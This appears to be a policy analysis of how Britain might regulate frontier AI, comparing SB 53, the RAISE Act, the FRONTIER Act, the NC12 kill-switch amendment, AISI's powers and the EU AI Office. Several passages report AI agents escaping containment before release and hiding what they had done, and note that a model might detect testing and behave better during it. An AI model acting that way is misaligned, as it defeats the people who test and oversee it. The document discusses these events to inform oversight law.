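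A developer can also design a model to stay under the threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A developer can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. SB 53 counts any further training of an existing model, but a distilled model is a new one, so its count starts at zero. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

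California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares universities and most start-ups, but it would also spare a company that had raised billions from investors and had no product to sell yet. The duties in the FRONTIER Act also vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan among his cosponsors.

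Computer Weekly reported that the House of Commons science committee asked the UK government in 2024 which criteria, such as computing power or a model's performance, would lead it to legislate. One answer would be to use computing power only to decide which developers must test their models. The results would then determine which other duties applied, and a regulator could bring a smaller model under the rules if it turned out to be dangerous. A developer could still avoid testing by staying below the computing threshold, but only until somebody examined its model.

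### Setting the standard and checking the model

Companies now decide how much risk is too much. The committee thinks the government should decide, and answer to Parliament for the decision. A definition could follow SB 53, which describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Under a British law with a similar standard, a developer would have to test for abilities that could lead to such an incident, then hand over the results and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

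If a model helped a thousand people commit one murder each, none of the killings would meet California's definition, because no single incident would be large enough. A developer could also make optimistic assumptions about the chance of a disaster, since nobody can calculate it. A limit on a model's abilities would be harder to manipulate. The government could, for example, forbid the release of any model that enables chemistry students to make a nerve agent. Testers could give the model to some students and not to others, then compare their plans without letting them make anything.

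A law giving government the right to examine models would have to specify how early examiners get access and to which version. Otherwise a company could comply by handing over a model two days before its launch, or a version with filters that block every dangerous question. Examiners need weeks and a version without the filters, because attackers often find ways around them. The company would also have to show that the model it later released was the one examiners had tested. It could supply a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the model's parameters, which changes if any of them does. But the company could still give the released model new tools, such as control of a computer, which might make it much more dangerous without changing the fingerprint.

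The FRONTIER Act would require independent auditors to check what a company claims about its own tests and precautions. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A company may also withhold evidence. On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Some secrecy is reasonable because the details could help competitors or attackers. A law might therefore let companies withhold them from the public but not from the regulator.

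Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs. They would see more than a visiting auditor, though they might become reluctant to criticise people they worked with every day. The committee also thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking other companies' systems. Compulsory audits would give British firms customers at home.

### Inside the company

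The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 escaped before their makers had released them. To prevent a repeat, a law would have to treat a company's internal use of a model as a kind of deployment. The company would have to isolate its test environments, limit what agents could do and record their actions. It would also have to give inspectors those records and the results of its own attempts to make agents escape.

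SB 53 does a little of this by requiring the largest developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months. Between summaries, a company could finish a model, use it to help build a successor and put the successor to work. A company might also describe risky work as research, so a British law would need to define internal use by what the AI agents can access, such as the internet or the company's own code.

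Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September after the OpenAI incident. In the letter, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements existed, whether they were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services, data centres and IT suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But this duty falls on the victims, who may not know that an AI system attacked them.

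Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment to that bill that would have required the national response team to send AISI technical details of incidents involving AI within 72 hours. It too relied on the victims to report first. The state laws require the developer to report. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

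These deadlines run from the moment the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents carelessly has less to report. SB 53 also may not cover an incident like OpenAI's. It counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and it counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents took steps to hide what they had done, so a court might accept that they met the deception test, but the company could argue that they came nowhere near a catastrophe. Parliament could avoid this argument by listing simple events, such as an agent getting onto the internet without permission, and requiring a report even if nobody is hurt, as airlines must do for near misses.

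Employees may be the only people who know that their company has stopped looking for such events. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but gives less help to an engineer on another team who notices something alarming. British law already protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety, but most people who build frontier models work in the United States.

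A company can also discourage disclosure without dismissing anyone. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. A useful law would void such agreements and let employees show confidential documents to the regulator.

### At release and afterwards

Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would list the ways the model could cause a disaster and, for each one, show either that the model lacked the abilities to cause it or that specific precautions would prevent it. An examiner could challenge each step. This is more demanding than publishing test scores, because the developer has to explain why the tests would have revealed the danger.

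A safety case can still become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although BAE Systems had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI developer with billions of pounds at stake in a launch would have an even stronger motive to find its model safe. The model might also detect that it was being tested and behave better during the tests.

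Open-weight releases need stricter rules, because the developer cannot recall the model and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer should therefore have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and perhaps offer it only as a paid service for the first few months. A company could evade this rule by publishing the weights through a foreign subsidiary. The committee says Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, and a British duty would have little effect on them.

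If a model causes harm, the victims need to be able to claim compensation. They would have to show what the model did and why, but the developer holds the records. A law could require the developer to disclose them and presume it at fault if it had kept none. However, liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. A company worth £10 billion cannot pay for £100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the last £90 billion. Compulsory insurance would partly help, since insurers would inspect a company before covering it.

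Fines can also be too small. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its main duties. New York will fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company that expected to earn $100 million from an early launch might decide to break the law and pay the fine.

### A general duty to prevent harm

The committee does not think that any one approach would be enough, and suggests that Britain may need five:

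- narrow laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Narrow laws could fill most of the ten gaps, but they cover only dangers that someone has foreseen. Criminal penalties deter people from misusing a model but do nothing about an agent that misbehaves without being told to. A general duty would cover both unforeseen dangers and agents acting on their own, because it would make the developer responsible for looking for them.

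Britain already has a general duty of this kind for workplaces. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. If the authorities prosecute, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An AI developer with the same duty that failed to monitor its agents would have to show that the cost of monitoring was grossly out of proportion to the risk, even if no rule had specifically required monitoring.

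The disadvantage of a general duty is its vagueness. AI developers would have to guess what is reasonably practicable, whereas builders can consult decades of guidance and court cases. Courts often look at what careful companies in the same business do, but only a few companies build frontier models and all of them may be careless. A general duty would therefore work better alongside narrow rules that set a minimum, which is roughly what the committee recommends.

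### Who could stop a model

The most detailed British proposal for a stop power is NC12, Alex Sobel's March 2026 amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He told MPs that it would let the government act when things went wrong or "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He also said it would cover the development of superintelligence in British data centres.

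The amendment's text is narrower than that. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, lets the government make regulations under which a minister could shut down a data centre or an AI system running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Somebody or something has already compromised an important computer system.
- An AI system contributed to this.
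- The compromise is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

Government could therefore use the power before a catastrophe happens, but only once a breach has occurred. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A company secretly developing a superintelligence would probably not have released it to anyone, so the power would not apply. Data centres used for training would still have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises.

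The amendment would apply equally to AI that has gone rogue and to an obedient system used by a criminal, although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* presents it as a response to rogue AI. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules, the owner could ask the High Court to cancel or change those actions and to award compensation.

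MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026 with dozens of others, and it did not get into the bill. The government could easily defeat proposals it disliked, and it rejected one for a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). But the bill already lets ministers give directions for national security purposes, and it covers data centres. Ministers may therefore get some of the kill-switch power Sobel wanted.

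In the United States, the FRONTIER Act focuses on information. The sponsors' summary lists duties such as risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and model cards (public descriptions of a model and its tests), but no power to stop a model. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as a stand-alone part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks the FRONTIER Act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

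A comprehensive federal law might also weaken the state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The same week Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, other House members proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links that bill directly to the Hugging Face incident.

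Neither bill seems to have had a vote in the full House or Senate by early December 2026, and both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Meanwhile, the president has acted without Congress. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, told the Lords on 4 June that an executive order that week required developers to submit new frontier models for review (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A review does not by itself stop a release, and any later president can revoke the order.

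Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill on 16 October, while the company was circulating it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds to define catastrophic risk but does not require the risk to be imminent. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

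British health and safety inspectors have a much broader power. If an inspector thinks that work on a building site will involve a risk of serious injury, the inspector can order it to stop at once. The employer can appeal to a tribunal but must obey the order in the meantime, unless the tribunal suspends it.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Proof needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | A breach of important computer systems, involving AI, that threatens catastrophe | A minister | Reasonable grounds to believe | High Court, against enforcement action |
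| FRONTIER Act | No stop power in the sponsors' summary | | | |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A court, at the government's request | The government must show the risk to the court | The court considers the case before any block |
| The committee's proposal | Limits on risk that the government would define | The government, answerable to Parliament | Not set in the report's summary | Not set in the report's summary |
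| Health and safety order | Risk of serious personal injury | An inspector | The inspector's opinion | Tribunal, while the order stays in force |

### How much proof to demand

Anthropic's draft protects companies well against a hostile government. A minister who could close a data centre on reasonable suspicion could threaten a company that had criticised the government or refused to work for the army. The threat alone might be enough, because a company would lose so much in a shutdown. Governments already interfere with access to models for other reasons. Onwurah reminded MPs in June that the US government had decided to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

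A shutdown can also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, because a data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI company. Closing the whole building could do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. And if data centres had to install a channel through which a minister could turn them off, a foreign intelligence service would try to get control of it. In the June debate, the chair of Parliament's national security committee said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses they had bought from China.

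If the standard of proof is strict, the harm may come before government can act. Suppose a test shows that a model can help a student make a nerve agent, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. A judge could reasonably find that the risk is serious but not imminent. The company could then publish the model's weights, and by the time the police discovered a plot, it would be too late to block the release.

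How much proof to demand should depend on how long the stop lasts. Suppose stopping a model costs £50 million a month, and releasing it would do £5 billion of damage if it is dangerous. Stopping it for a month is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is greater than:

£50 million ÷ £5 billion = 1%

A two-year stop would cost £1.2 billion, so the chance of the damage would have to exceed 24 per cent. If the government had to prove that danger was more likely than not, it would have to allow the release of a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing the damage. This calculation assumes that ministers use the power honestly and that the stop prevents the harm, so the true thresholds should be higher.

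Parliament could therefore allow a short stop on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence to extend it. It already lets police hold a terrorism suspect for up to 48 hours on reasonable suspicion, but requires a judge's permission to hold the person longer. Similarly, a regulator might stop a model for a week and then have to persuade a judge that it needed more time. A minister could still abuse such a power, but a week's closure would be a much weaker threat than an indefinite one. NC12 requires a report to Parliament within seven days, but sets no end date for the shutdown.

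### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company with revenue of $2 billion a year trains the trillion-parameter model described above, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers use the model for three months to write software. Shortly before launch, a test shows that the model can help chemistry students plan how to make a nerve agent. The company adds a filter that refuses such questions, decides the problem is solved and sells access to customers in California and Britain. AISI's experts think attackers will get round the filter.

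| | Training | Internal use | The failed test | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Send summaries of the risks (California) | Do what the framework says | Publish a report on the model; the state cannot stop it |
| FRONTIER Act | Keep a risk-management framework | Continue to assess the risks | An auditor may find out and object | Publish a model card and report serious incidents |
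| Anthropic's draft | No block without an imminent danger | The same | The government could go to court but might well lose | The same, until somebody plans an attack |
| NC12 | Only a British data centre must prepare for a shutdown | No power to act | No power to act | No power to act unless the model contributes to a breach of computer systems |
| A law that filled all ten gaps | Give examiners access | Contain the model, keep records and report escapes | Show that the filter works | Wait if the government orders it |

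Under SB 53, whether a company may release a model depends largely on the company's own framework. If the company has promised there not to release a model with a certain ability, releasing one would break the law. But it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have blocked such a release, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

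NC12 would not apply if terrorists used the model to make a nerve agent, even after they had killed thousands of people, because making a nerve agent does not compromise a computer system. It would apply if the model helped someone hack the electricity grid, but only after the hackers had got in.

Under a law that filled all ten gaps, the company would have to convince the government before the launch. AISI might spend two weeks trying to get past the filter and give ministers the results. If AISI succeeded, ministers could delay the release until the company had built a better filter. If AISI failed, the model would go on sale, but the company would have to report any customer who later got past the filter, and then fix the problem or withdraw the model. If the company had published the weights, it could neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model, because anyone with a copy could delete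 the filter.

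## Whether a safety institute can enforce duties

In that example, the law lets AISI's experts attack the filter. At present they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The government set AISI up in 2023 as part of a department, without an Act of Parliament, so it has no legal powers or legal existence of its own. Ministers have already changed its name, and they could change its purpose or close it without a vote.

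### The record of voluntary cooperation

AISI was set up to do scientific work. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said the institute's research would inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its work as testing leading models before release, helping companies make them safer, advising governments and funding research.

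AISI measures, among other things, how long a hacking task a model can reliably finish, judged by the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 it published results showing that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan told Parliament, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. Several other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Companies therefore benefit from giving AISI access, because it finds flaws they would otherwise have to find themselves.

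Leading companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit that governments could test their models before release, but the institute's access was incomplete at first. By May 2024 it had still been unable to get some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused and to publish its reasons.

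Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In January 2026 ministers said that more than 30 models had been tested, but they did not separate tests before release from tests after it. In July Narayan named only Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as giving access to unreleased closed models, though companies he did not name, such as Meta and xAI, had not necessarily refused.

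The arrangement broke down in September 2026 because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The companies' goodwill had little to do with the breakdown. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model.

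The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so it may have been longer. AISI could still have tested the three models after their launch, as any customer could, but by then attackers could use them too.

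A British legal right of access to the models might have helped, because a White House request is not law and the companies could have replied that British law left them no choice. If the US government had issued a legal order, the companies would have had to disobey one government or keep the models out of Britain.

### What the companies have promised

An examiner with access to a model can learn what it can do, but for now the companies decide how to respond. They do this in their own safety frameworks, which leading developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They quoted the passages that justified each mark.

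Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it matched the best competitor on every criterion, which was 54 per cent:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
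| Treatment: what precautions the company will take | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how it looks for dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how it measures risk and how much it accepts | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without any scientific advance. Any company could appoint an executive responsible for risk, but the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing serious steps like pausing development.

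The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them was the lead author of the standard they used to score the companies. Other experts might have weighted the criteria differently. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. But a regulator enforcing the frameworks would face the same difficulty, because it could hold a company only to what the company had written.

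One of the simplest proposals is to make companies' existing voluntary commitments binding. The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that the government's promised AI bill would do this and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Ritchie thinks the principles agreed in Seoul could largely supply the safety requirements he wants, and complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models. But a company that has promised only to consider a pause could meet that commitment without pausing, even if it were binding. If Parliament made the companies' frameworks binding, it would also have to specify what they must contain.

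### Four ways to divide the work

The proposals for AISI differ over who could force a company to hand over a model and who could act on a bad result:

| Arrangement | If a company withholds a model | If AISI finds the model dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| AISI stays a voluntary tester | Ministers can ask again or criticise the company in public | AISI tells the company and ministers |
| AISI gets a legal right of access | A court can order access or impose a fine | AISI tells the company and ministers |
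| AISI becomes the regulator | AISI can penalise the company | AISI can order changes |
| A separate regulator uses AISI's findings | The regulator can penalise the company | The regulator decides what to do |

Ministers have so far kept to the first arrangement. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark restated the government's policy of regulating AI at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions. The institute is not asking for such functions either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to work with the industry on good practice that might later become formal standards.

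Company engineers can be candid with AISI because it cannot fine anybody, and this is the best reason to leave it as it is. An engineer can tell a voluntary tester which attacks worried the company most without a lawyer in the room. AISI can also change its tests overnight, whereas a regulator might have to consult first. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has recruited well despite paying less than the companies do. Some of its researchers presumably joined to study models that nobody outside the companies had seen, so if the institute lost access, it might lose staff as well as information.

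AISI's independence is weaker, because it needs the companies' permission to do its most important work and so has a reason not to embarrass them. Its leaders still warned, in the letter that the prime minister read to MPs on 30 November, reproduced by Byrne, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI is also closer to ministers than to Parliament. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to press for a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier.

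Lord Tarassenko's proposal for a consultation combined a statutory footing for AISI with a legal right to test companies' models. These are separate changes. A statute that only established AISI would make it harder for ministers to close or redirect it, but would not give it access to any more models. The government said in January 2025 that it would put AISI on a statutory footing, but this did not necessarily include a right to test models.

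A right of access would end AISI's dependence on the companies' permission, and it could become law fairly soon, since AISI already has people who know how to use it. It would probably have little effect on hiring. It is harder to judge how much less candid the companies would be with AISI. A court cannot make an engineer volunteer a suspicion, even though it can make a company hand over a model and its test records. AISI would still have to rely on ministers to act against a dangerous model.

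In his LabourList article, Alex Sobel preferred the third arrangement, calling AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its technical expertise. ControlAI also proposes an independent regulator built on AISI in a briefing. This arrangement is attractive because the people who understood a test result could act on it the same day. A regulator that had to ask another body what the result meant would be slower, and a company's lawyers could exploit any misunderstanding between the two.

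But AISI helps companies improve their safeguards. If it also enforced duties and a filter it had recommended failed, it would have to decide whether to punish the company for following its advice. Its researchers would also spend part of their time writing rules and defending decisions in court, which is not what most of them joined to do. Companies would tell AISI less if they knew it could fine them. AISI's greater power over companies would also give them more reason to win over its staff, some of whom might hope to work for them one day.

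The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leans towards the fourth arrangement. It wants to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation that has made AISI's work possible, but notes that cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It wants the government to use research from bodies such as AISI to set the limits on risk, which a separate regulator could enforce.

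British aviation already separates investigation from enforcement. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and does not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can punish them. Pilots can speak more freely to investigators because the law restricts what can be done with their statements. Investigators do not depend on goodwill, though, because they have a legal right to enter premises and take evidence.

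The same combination could work for AI. AISI would have a right to examine models, but only the regulator could punish companies. The law would have to specify what AISI must tell the regulator. Companies would treat AISI researchers as inspectors if AISI had to share everything, but the regulator might never hear about a dangerous model if AISI could keep everything to itself. One solution would be to make AISI report its test results while keeping employees' explanations confidential, except where they revealed an immediate danger.

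A separate regulator would also need its own experts to question what AISI told it. Such experts are scarce, and the two bodies would compete for them with each other and with the companies. The science committee said in 2024 that £10 million of support for existing regulators, particularly Ofcom, was "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge". Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest also using private testing firms. AISI would help set the requirements for these firms, and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them. A regulator could then use the certified firms for routine checks and save AISI's time for the most worrying models.

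### What happened with Ofcom

The Online Safety Act 2023 put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of online safety. Ofcom was already established and hiring for the work, so a new AI regulator would probably take longer to start operating.

In the January debate, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara complained about Ofcom's slow codes of practice and mentioned legal challenge "or the fear of it", according to Parallel Parliament. The fear alone can do harm, because a regulator that expects a lawsuit consults for longer, collects more evidence and leaves out measures it cannot easily defend. Actual lawsuits cause delay too. In 2025 the foundation that runs Wikipedia challenged the government's rules for classifying online services and lost, but Ofcom had postponed its register of the largest services in the meantime.

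Twenty-one months passed between the Online Safety Act becoming law in October 2023 and the main duties to protect children taking effect. AISI's figures show what such a delay could mean for AI. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every five months, then over 21 months it grows by a factor of:

2^(21/5) ≈ 18

If the trend continues, rules written for models that could do an hour's worth of hacking would take effect when models could do 18 hours' worth. The trend may not last, but the newest models exceeded it.

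Much of this delay came from the design of the Act, under which the main safety duties did not apply until the codes explaining them were ready. Parliament could instead write the most important duties into an AI Act and set the date on which they begin, whether or not the codes are finished. Companies would then be unsure for some months how to comply, which is a real drawback, but they would also have a reason to help finish the codes quickly.

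Stevenson's other example was a joint forum on digital regulation that includes Ofcom and the financial, competition and data protection regulators. He said the forum has no statutory backing, its members have no duty to work together, and they do not share powers when action is needed. He compared it to a think tank. If AISI and a separate regulator divided the work, they could end up in the same position unless the law required them to share information.

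Ofcom's experience with staff and money is more encouraging. Baroness Lloyd told peers that Ofcom had recruited online safety experts from technology platforms, the police, charities and universities. It also charges fees to the industries it regulates. An AI regulator could do the same, so that fees rather than taxes paid the high salaries needed to attract engineers from the frontier companies.

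### The American centre and the European AI Office

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation resembles AISI more than Ofcom. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, without an Act of Congress, and renamed it in June 2025. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. It tested models by agreement with their developers. In October 2026 AISI referred to a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the same body, renamed again.

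Recent American demands on developers have come from the White House. President Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but in October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. The White House can make such demands and drop them quickly, as it dropped its request to keep new models from AISI.

The European Union has gone furthest towards making one body both examiner and enforcer. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. All developers of such models must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on their models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have four further duties:

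- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to track serious incidents and report them
- to protect the model against theft and other security threats

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify dangerous models below the threshold as having systemic risk or change the threshold. These provisions address some of the problems that a fixed threshold causes.

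The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $2 billion, 3 per cent would be $60 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But a developer does not need the Office's permission to release a model, so the Commission may have to order the recall of a dangerous model after people have started using it.

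The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them with fines followed a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The postponement the EU agreed in May 2026 mainly affected other parts of the Act, such as the rules on software for choosing job applicants.

By December 2026 the Office had held its enforcement powers for four months, too short a time to judge it by its penalties. Its main achievement was a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they are meeting their duties. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, so a regulator now sets some of the framework's contents, which companies used to choose. The code was due in May 2025 and came out in July, but the duties still began in August because the Act had fixed the date.

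OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. Most of these companies were therefore willing to cooperate with a body that can punish them. This is some evidence against the fear that Britain would lose cooperation if it passed a law, but it is not conclusive, because companies have more to lose by leaving the EU, with about 450 million people, than by leaving Britain. Signing a code also does not show that engineers speak as frankly to the AI Office as they do to AISI.

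The Office has had to look outside for some of its expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing models, including for biological risks and loss of control. It generally has to hire EU citizens, which excludes many of the people who build frontier models. It is also not fully independent, since the Commission that employs its staff promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. US tariff threats could make the Commission reluctant to fine an American company. A British regulator inside a ministry would face the same pressure, which is a reason to put it at arm's length.

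Britain could also copy the EU's practice of starting duties before penalties. Parliament could pass a short bill giving AISI a right of access to models, and have a regulator begin fining companies later. AISI would then have access while the regulator was still hiring. If the bill fixed the start date for fines, ministers would need Parliament's agreement to delay it.

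## Whether one country's law can bind a global industry

A British regulator could collect a fine only from a company with money, staff or customers in Britain. The largest AI developers have all three there, but most build their models elsewhere. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants new duties on developers, but concedes that the most advanced models come mostly from American and Chinese firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

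Opponents of a national law can build a strong case on that concession. Parliament cannot stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a model, and if the company publishes the weights, anyone in Britain can download them the same day. A national law would therefore leave British people facing the same dangerous models, while giving companies a new reason to put their next laboratory or data centre in another country. Britain has investment to lose. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath said that Britain ranked third in the world for investment in AI.

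This objection is much stronger against a ban meant to prevent extinction than against the rights committee's general AI law. If a chatbot gives British customers ruinous financial advice, a British law can take it off sale in Britain. But an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger Britain wherever it was built.

Lord Tarassenko said in the same debate that he had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and thought a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He did not explain why in the four minutes he had to speak. He also suggested considering a legal right to test models, which would likewise have to bind American companies. But a test would cost a company far less than a moratorium, so the company would have less reason to evade it.

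Baroness Neville-Jones said the United States would not regulate AI development while Donald Trump was president, and would more probably obstruct countries that tried. This was also why she wanted reporting duties at home. She was right about the obstruction, at least for a time, since in the autumn the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI. The June executive order did not prove her wrong about regulation, because the frontier model review it set up is voluntary, although Baroness Alexander of Cleveden described it to peers as a requirement.

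### What a middle-sized country can reach

Britain has the most power over work done within its borders. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and has kept its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require the company to test its models, contain its agents and report large training runs, even if the computers were in the United States. Google could respond by moving the work to California, but it would lose researchers who did not want to leave London, and it would probably accept a modest duty to avoid that. It would be much less likely to accept a ban on its main ambition. A ban only in Britain would also restrain Google DeepMind while its rivals in San Francisco carried on, which is the competition problem that supporters of regulation want the law to solve.

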